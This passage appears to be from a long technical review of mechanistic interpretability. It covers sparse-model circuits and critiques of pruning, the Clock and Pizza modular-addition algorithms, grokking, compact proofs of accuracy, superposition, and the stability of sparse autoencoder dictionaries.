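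Suppose, using invented numbers, that the product is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at each of four other tokens. The actual formula for the shares gives the opening mark e⁶ / (e⁶ + 4) ≈ 403 / 407, or about 99%. If the mark's value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other values are zero, the layer outputs about +0.99 or −0.99. The output raises the score of the double closing mark if it is positive and the score of the single one if it is negative.

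Gao and colleagues checked the circuit in two ways. To see whether it was sufficient, they ablated every node outside it, and the remaining 12 nodes still did the task almost perfectly. To see whether circuits were necessary, they ablated only the circuit's nodes, and performance on the tasks became much worse. Both checks matter because a sufficient circuit might be only one of several routes to the answer, and a necessary part might be something that every task needs, such as a node that keeps the other activations at a normal level.

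These checks do not establish what each node means, so the researchers also changed activations by hand and compared the results with their descriptions. They then looked at what the nodes did across ordinary code, where some but not all kept a single meaning. The researchers interpreted three circuits, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took about a day of one researcher's work.

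The circuit for closing lists passed a harder test. Python lists open and close with square brackets, and a list inside another list needs two closing brackets at the end. According to Gao and colleagues, the model detects opening brackets, averages the detector's activation over all the tokens so far, and predicts a double closing bracket if the average is high enough. If so, the model should close a nested list with only one bracket when the list is long, because the average falls as tokens are added. Two opening brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket over ten. The complete, unpruned model did make this mistake. It also closed a simple list with two brackets when the researchers put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

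That is better evidence than the ablations, because the researchers worked out from the circuit how the full model would fail on new inputs.

### Circuit size, ability and cost

To compare sparse and dense models fairly, Gao and colleagues chose one of each that predicted ordinary Python code equally well, then pruned both. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given task loss.

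Making a model sparser without changing its total number of weights makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model can offset the worse predictions. When the researchers added neurons and channels but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, predictions improved and circuits shrank, because each neuron had fewer connections. More training data also improved predictions but generally made circuits larger.

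Circuit size is only one measure of complexity, and a smaller circuit can be more complex by another measure. A person who knows when a node is active may still have to explain how strongly it is active. The researchers therefore tested whether two values were enough for each node in a circuit. Models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test, although their circuits were larger.

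Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. One reason is that graphics processors are fastest at multiplying full blocks of numbers, while the nonzero weights of a sparse model are scattered. According to Gao and colleagues, an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second on full blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. They think even hardware built for sparse models could not match the efficiency of dense ones, and do not expect sparse models to reach the abilities of the leading systems.

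Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this as an open problem. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports on larger sparse models, with about 416 million total weights, trained to predict steps in mathematical proofs. But in the sparsest of these, 10% of the weights are nonzero, compared with about 0.1% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

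### Whether pruning finds what the model does

The main criticism concerns pruning. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse and dense models on simple English stories and pruned them for three tasks. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, as Gao and colleagues had found. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

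Drori then tested pruning on a nonsensical task. In the normal version, the model completes sentences such as "when Mia ran home," with "she" or "he". In the altered version, the correct next word is "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Training on stories should not teach a model this rule. Yet pruning found a circuit that followed it with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the normal task. So pruning can sometimes assemble a circuit for a behaviour the model does not have.

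Another experiment used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. In all the examples used for pruning, the two people were opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the pronoun to the first person's sex or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model gave the correct word a probability of about 81% even when both people were the same sex, so it could not have been relying mainly on the second method. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when both people were the same sex, so reading one of them would have given the wrong explanation of the model.

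Some nodes also changed their meaning. One was active on men's names in the full model and on women's names after pruning. A commenter on Drori's post, who had seen similar problems with another method, suggests this may happen because a procedure that can ablate many nodes at once can choose ones whose effects cancel out to give the correct answer. The commenter recommends ablating random or deliberately unfavourable selections of the nodes outside the circuit, so that the circuit has to work in all of those cases.

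Drori did not test the quotation circuit, so these results do not refute it. Drori also set ablated nodes to zero instead of their average, which usually gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. With averages, the pronoun task took about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which ablated nodes take values drawn at random from ordinary text. The evidence for the list-closing circuit is stronger, because its predictions came true in the full model. The 16-fold difference in size is less certain, because it depends on pruning throughout. Drori thinks researchers should check whether the difference remains with a better pruning method, and does not take the results as evidence against sparse training.

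### How much of a whole sparse model people can read

The quotation circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect its main components to the rest of the model. In the list-closing circuit, the main channels have 283 edges, and the parts the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. The researchers doubt anyone could have traced that circuit without knowing the task in advance.

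Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many single weights have a simple description across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. Another language model then wrote a short condition for those places, such as "the current token is a number". The condition passed if restoring the weight only where the condition held undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

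About 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models had conditions that reliably passed on text not used to write them. The figure was 9.6% for one of Drori's sparse models, 1.5% for its dense counterpart and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, another dense model. Sparse training helps, but about 85% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model still had no reliable short description. Some of them may have a simple role that the conditions could not express, because the conditions covered only a few neighbouring tokens. For one weight in the quotation circuit, no condition on the current token alone worked, but one that also included up to eight earlier tokens did. Even a condition that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight does.

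Interpreting a whole model one circuit at a time would take a very long time. A model with ten million nonzero weights could be divided into about 1.1 million circuits of nine edges, and one researcher interpreting a circuit a day would need about 3,000 years to finish. This is only a rough illustration, because circuits can share weights and most behaviours probably need more than nine edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted. Software might do much of the work, but a person would still have to understand a million descriptions.

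### From the sparse model to the one in use

Like the rule list for recidivism, a sparse model trained from scratch does not explain the model that people use. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained a four-layer sparse model together with "bridges", small functions that translate between the two models' activations at every stage. Training rewarded accurate translations. It also rewarded matching the dense model's predictions in hybrid runs, in which one model does the first part of the calculation and the other finishes it.

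The researchers then changed one channel in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one. For text containing a double quotation mark, they set the channel that records the type of mark to its value for a single mark. The dense model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. In a second task, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's predictions moved in the expected direction, but less steeply.

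This shows that people can use the sparse model to find changes that steer the dense one. It does not yet show that the dense model normally reaches its answers by the same steps. To explain the dense model, the sparse model would have to match its intermediate results on a stated range of inputs, and the bridges would have to translate nearly all of them. Ablating the translated circuit should damage the dense model's performance on that task but have little effect on other tasks. People should also be able to use the sparse circuit to predict new mistakes in the dense model, as they could with the list-closing circuit, although that circuit came from a sparse model without bridges. The hybrid runs are only a partial check, since each switches between the models once and eight stages allow 2⁸ = 256 ways to mix the two.

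Gao and colleagues call the bridge results preliminary. They suggest saving computation by training a bridged model only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from the dense model instead. They replace each weight matrix with two matrices that contain many zeros and whose product gives nearly the same outputs on sample text. This creates new units between the two matrices, each with relatively few connections, which researchers can ablate like neurons. When they replaced a single matrix, the method worked even in a model with 27 billion weights.

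They also replaced all 48 attention and neuron-layer matrices of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and compared the result with a sparse model that they had trained from scratch. Both models had about 26.8 million nonzero weights. After some further training, the replacement had a loss of 3.44, against 3.45 for the sparse model, and needed less than 1% as much text. On two of four tasks, the circuits were about equally good. On the other two, ablating the sparse model's circuits did almost no harm or improved its performance, so those circuits were not necessary. But this sparse model had about a third as many nonzero weights as the dense original, so the comparison is weak evidence about models that keep one weight in 1,000.

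The replacement also differs somewhat from the original GPT-2. Its loss was 3.90 before the further training, which trained it to predict text well, not to match GPT-2. Its low loss afterward therefore does not show that it still computes what GPT-2 computes.

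## A small network that adds numbers, taken apart

Most of the computation in the sparse models remained unexplained. Researchers have come much closer to fully explaining an ordinary dense network, though it does only one simple task. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. Clock times work the same way modulo 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

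The network takes the two numbers and an equals sign as input and scores each of the 113 possible answers. It has one attention layer, one layer of 512 neurons and about 226,000 weights. The neuron layer alone needs 131,072 multiplications for one sum, which would take a person about 15 days at ten seconds each. The task is a good test of decomposition because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, so researchers can check an explanation on all of them.

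### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers then becomes adding two angles. Whole turns make no difference to an angle, just as multiples of 113 make no difference to the remainder. The network does this at a few frequencies at once, in four steps:

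1. The embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and neuron layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights calculate cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
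4. The network adds up these cosines over its frequencies, and the c with the highest total is its answer.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Since 113 is prime, this happens only when c is the correct remainder.

For example, 5 + 4 modulo 7 is 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. With k = 1, w is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine are about −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The identities give (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22 for the cosine of the summed angle and (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97 for its sine. These are the cosine and sine for 2, so c = 2 gets a score of 1.

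### Why the network uses several frequencies

With one frequency, the right answer wins, but its neighbours come close. Adding the cosines for more frequencies pushes them down:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
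| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

The right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer grows from 0.38 to 1.60 and then 3.50 as more frequencies are added. Each frequency adds one point to the right answer's score, but which wrong answers score highly varies from one frequency to another.

The problem is worse modulo 113, where the highest-scoring wrong answer at any single frequency scores about 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so its total over the two is almost zero. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores highly at both (0.994 and 0.961), so the network needs a third frequency, such as 52, to lower its total.

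### Evidence from weights and ablations

The researchers found the algorithm by applying the Fourier transform, Marr's example of a computation with several algorithms, to the network's weights and activations. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were significant in the embedding, and the later layers used five of them. The weights from the neurons to the scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Combining the neurons' activations according to these patterns gave close matches to the cosine and sine of w(a+b), which explained 93% to 98% of the variance.

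Ablations supported this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. When the researchers instead removed the ten patterns from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas that each used a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change.

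This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the quotation circuit because it covers the whole network and every possible input. But the formula for the scores accounts for only 95% of their variance, so it leaves out part of what the network does. The network works better without the remainder, which suggests that the remainder is noise, although nobody has explained it.

The useful elements here are frequencies, each spread over many neurons. This fits Zednik's point that the numbers inside a network may not be the elements that explain it. Researchers can also miss the elements by looking for the wrong kind of pattern. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use all frequencies, which suggested a much less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to the use of a Fourier transform suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if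 each number is written as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁹, which is 6. When the numbers are reordered by their exponents, a few frequencies can be enough to describe the computation.

### How the algorithm forms during training

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon gave the right answers for the training pairs but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

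Knowing the five frequencies, the researchers could measure what was happening before the jump in two ways. The restricted loss keeps only these frequencies in the scores. The excluded loss removes them and tests the network on its training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised pairs without using the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, its ordinary loss barely changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network was gradually starting to rely on the circular algorithm. After that, weight decay, a part of training that shrinks weights, removed the memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly fell.

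The explanation therefore showed that a gradual process produced the seemingly sudden jump. But these measures require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and the researchers could not predict when the jump would come.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found further evidence that the algorithm forms early. Simpler networks trained with many wrong labels got only 0.40% of answers right, but the positions of their waves already followed the correct rule. Idealised networks built from these positions got 95.8% right. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) warns that conclusions about grokking from a single training run can be misleading. Nanda and colleagues had repeated their training from four other random starting points and found the same algorithm each time, with three or four frequencies that differed between runs. The training also went through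 the same phases, though the later ones came at different times.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Other networks seem to add differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of transformer trained to add modulo 59. One, a standard transformer similar to Nanda and colleagues' network, seemed to use the algorithm described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other always gave the two numbers equal attention, so its attention layer could not multiply one by the other. They concluded that it used a different algorithm, the Pizza.

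The Pizza algorithm also places both numbers on a circle, but then it takes the point halfway between them, which lies inside the circle. The direction of this point from the centre narrows the sum down to one answer, much as one might identify a slice of pizza. The score for each answer is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c)).

The first factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The second is the Clock's score. In the example modulo 7 with k = 1, the distance is 0.90 for 5 and 4 but only 0.22 for 5 and 1, so the right answer's score exceeds the next highest by 0.34 for the first pair and by 0.08 for the second. On a clock face, the algorithm fails completely for numbers that are exactly opposite each other. The halfway point is the centre both for 1 and 7 and for 2 and 8, so the algorithm can't tell their sums, 8 and 10,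 apart.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by restricting the equal-attention network to a single circle. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. The network got only 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the numbers. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. The standard network got every sum right with three circles.

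### What the neurons calculate

Nanda and colleagues described the neuron layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Zhong and colleagues checked this step for the Pizza by running the layer on every input, but did not explain it. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out what the neurons do in an equal-attention network.

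Each neuron works mainly with one frequency and has its own shift φ, an angle that moves its wave sideways. Setting aside the Pizza's distance factor, the neuron receives cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ) and turns negative values into zero. It then multiplies the result by cos(wc + 2φ) and adds the product to the score for c. The shifts of the neurons that share a frequency are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up their contributions is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area is ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), which is the score the algorithm needs. The neurons' estimate was off by only 3% to 5% on average.

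In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar arrangement in networks without attention that add modulo 23. A single neuron gives a noisy signal, but the noise cancels across many neurons with evenly spread shifts. They also analysed how a neuron ends up with its frequency, in a simplified setting. Several frequencies compete during training, and the one that wins starts out strong by chance, with its input and output waves well aligned.

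Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks to see how general their explanation was. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, as the explanation requires. Another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 neurons. So the explanation does not fit every network equally well, even when the design and task are the same.

### Whether the procedures are one family

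Yip and colleagues also found that although the neurons in their main network seemed to carry out the Pizza algorithm, the Clock formula matched the final scores better, explaining 98% of the variance compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. This was because most neurons also had a weaker wave at twice the main frequency. That wave raises the right answer's score when the two numbers are nearly opposite, where the Pizza algorithm is weak. A network's scores can therefore look like the Clock's even if most of its computation follows the Pizza.

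Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not arise in practice. They examined the inputs to the neurons in two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one labelled Clock and the other Pizza. For all the neurons that shared a frequency, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in the inputs. Plotted in those dimensions, the inputs formed the filled disc that the Pizza algorithm produces, whereas the Clock algorithm should have put them on the edge of a circle.

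This seriously challenges the idea that the attention layer has already combined the angles by multiplication. It does not overturn all of Nanda and colleagues' evidence, because they measured the neurons' outputs, and the neurons themselves could complete the multiplication. The theoretical part of the argument also assumes that each neuron receives a simple sum of one wave for a and one for b, which is not always true in the later layers of deeper networks.

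In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose a more general description that covers all these networks. They compare the networks to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each frequency favours a group of possible answers, and only the right answer is in every group. The groups are approximate because a prime modulus such as 113 cannot be split into factors. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the researchers' experiments matched this prediction.

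Such a description is useful for comparing networks, but it cannot replace the account by Yip and colleagues because it leaves out most of the steps they worked out. Basic questions also remain open. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why some one-layer networks use every available frequency while those that learn their own embeddings use only a few, or how many neurons each frequency needs.

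### Using proofs to measure understanding

Researchers can still disagree about a network this small, so they need a way to tell how much an explanation explains. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest using the explanation to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but that proof is very long. A good explanation should make a much shorter proof possible without lowering the proven accuracy much. A proof's length here is the number of operations a computer needs to check the network's weights.

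They tried this on a different task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their 151 small transformers, which had an attention layer but no neurons, were right 99.92% of the time on average. The attention layer finds the largest number by giving each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copying the number with the most weight.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, but the researchers proved that they did not have to check them all. If a network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on related inputs with four. For example, they could cover (12, 50, 35, 20) by checking inputs such as (12, 50, 12, 20) and (35, 50, 35, 20). In even shorter proofs, they considered only two numbers at a time and relied on more of the explanation.

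| Method of proof | Approximate operations | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check pairs, with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

Checking combinations of three makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the proven accuracy by another 25 points. The networks' actual accuracy stays the same, but the proven accuracy falls because the proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

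The cruder version finds the worst case for two parts of the network separately, even if one occurs when an input number is 10 and the other when the same number is 40. The better version splits one part into an average and a small remainder, then combines the average with the other part before looking for the worst case.

Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same kind gave better results for networks that matched the explanation more closely, although the relationship was loose. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used such proofs to compare a new explanation of another kind of network with an earlier one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method rewards explanations for being both accurate and simple. But it only evaluates explanations that people have already found, and Gross and colleagues say their proofs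 produced no qualitatively new insights.

### Why small errors add up

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is the error that remains when an explanation only approximates the network. Gross and colleagues tried to simplify three of a network's matrices separately before multiplying them together. Each simplification was nearly right, but they had no explanation of how the errors combined, so the proof had to allow for the worst possible combination. This worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful.

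The problem gets worse with more layers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how to build such proofs from features that span several layers, and bounds the error as follows:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + the layer's own error,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 3 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 295. The actual error might be tiny, because errors in different directions can partly cancel. But a proof can rely on that only if someone can show that they cancel.

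Yip and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with the adding network. They could prove from the weights alone, without running every input, that the neurons' estimates of the area were off by at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. These bounds are at least ten times the actual error. The errors partly cancel where the rectangles are too crowded in one place and too sparse in the next, but they did not know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently.

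Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors stay small. They suggest estimating how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. This would give up the certainty of a proof, but it might work for larger networks.

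## Splitting a language model's activations into features

Standard mathematics was enough to find the elements of the adding network, which does one known task, but nobody can list in advance the elements of a language model, which does countless tasks. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Knowing that this neuron is active tells us very little about the input.

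### Three features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) propose that a network can store more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own direction, spread over several neurons. They call this superposition.

In a layer with only two neurons, the activations are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and a feature is a direction in that plane. Two features can lie at right angles, so that moving the point along one direction does not affect the other. Three features have to overlap, and they overlap least when they point 120 degrees apart.

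The next layer measures how active a feature is by multiplying the point's coordinates by those of the feature's direction and adding the products. If only feature A is active, with a strength of 1, the result is 1 for A and −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, for each of B and C. A threshold that sets negative results to zero removes these two false readings.

| Active features | Readings of A, B and C | After the threshold |
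|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active at once, each is recovered at half its strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out completely. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. If each of the three is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, about 90% of the inputs with any active feature have just one. If each is active on half of inputs, only 43% do.

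Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then recover the original. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) writes the two steps as h = Wx and y = max(0, Wᵀh + b), where W holds the directions and b shifts the thresholds. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were often active kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two opposite pairs. When they were absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon.

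Real models have room for far more features. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even in models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. For example, a model might have a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, each with a different next token. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the model can predict that token with certainty but has to split its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron is on in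 two situations, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two situations. This convinced Bricken and colleagues to leave the model unchanged and look for features in its activations after training.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that they trained to rebuild the model's activations from a few features at a time. Its first layer, the encoder, takes a list of activations x and calculates a strength for each feature i:

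fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

The second layer, the decoder, adds up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

There are usually many more features than activations. Researchers call the whole set of directions a dictionary. In the version that Anthropic later used, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …).

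The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ of each direction because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to match, without changing the rebuilt activations.

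People have to work out what each feature means by reading the texts on which it is active, or have another language model propose a description, because the procedure doesn't assign meanings. An autoencoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers. Bricken and colleagues considered more powerful search methods, but worried that these could recover features that the model itself cannot access.

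### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with one attention layer and one layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion samples of the neurons' activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

One of its features responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but these made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the feature affected the output rather than only reflecting a pattern in the data. No single neuron matched the feature, and the neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers trained a second transformer from a different random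 start, its dictionary contained a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91. The researchers chose features that were easy to check for this detailed study, so the Arabic feature is probably clearer than most.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using activations from halfway through its layers. They found features for the Golden Gate Bridge, neuroscience and security flaws in code. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoders were trained only on activations from text.

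| Features in the dictionary | Inactive on all of 10 million tokens | Approximate number left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, which a patient person could read through. But in the largest dictionary, reading one description of every feature that was active at all would take almost a century of full-time work, at a minute each. The dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and they covered only one point in the model.

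### What happens when the dictionary grows

If features are the elements that matter, dictionaries of different sizes should contain the same ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features "canonical" if it is unique, leaves nothing out and contains no feature that can be divided further.

They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, each twice the size of the one before. Then they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. They classed a feature as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. Adding new features usually reduced the error, which means the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Adding the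 other features usually increased it, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new compared with the smallest. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest dictionary has no similar feature. The reconstruction error fell with every doubling of dictionary size, from 2.72 to 1.14, so the dictionary did not seem complete at any size.

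Larger dictionaries also divide activations into different features. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three more specific features in a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues later found that features can also merge. Suppose a model has directions for three colours and three shapes, all one unit long and at right angles to each other. A small dictionary might contain these six features and rebuild a blue square from "blue" and "square", whose strengths add up to 2. A larger dictionary has room for all nine combinations. A single "blue square" feature needs a strength of only √2 ≈ 1.41, so it reduces the sparsity penalty by about 30% without adding any information. The merged feature comes from the autoencoder's training, and the model itself may well keep colour and shape separate.

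To see how common this is, the researchers trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary instead of on activations. It rebuilt each direction from about four pieces, chosen from a set of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces for scientists, famous people, German things and words beginning with a capital E, among others. A language model given descriptions of a feature's pieces picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

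This is good evidence that many features have recognisable parts, but the pieces explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, leaving much of what distinguishes the features unexplained. Even if someone can divide the Einstein direction, GPT-2 might still use it as a whole. Leask and colleagues also studied only two language models, and their dictionaries were all smaller than those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

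### What happens when training starts again

Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Both received the same data in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed.

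The features in a dictionary have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair them across dictionaries in a way that maximized overall similarity, once using the encoders' weights and once using the decoders' directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met both conditions, and 30% did for a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no partner in any of the other eight.

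Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the algorithm could pair it only with an unrelated feature that responded to word fragments. A researcher who trains a single autoencoder will therefore miss features that another run would have found.

The amount of agreement depends on the type of autoencoder. Most of these used TopK, a rule that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features instead of applying a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between autoencoders trained with the penalty, like Anthropic's, and earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries of that kind found that over 90% of features were shared. So the 30% figure may not apply to the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. But larger dictionaries agreed less than smaller ones, which makes it less likely that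 a large enough dictionary will settle the matter.

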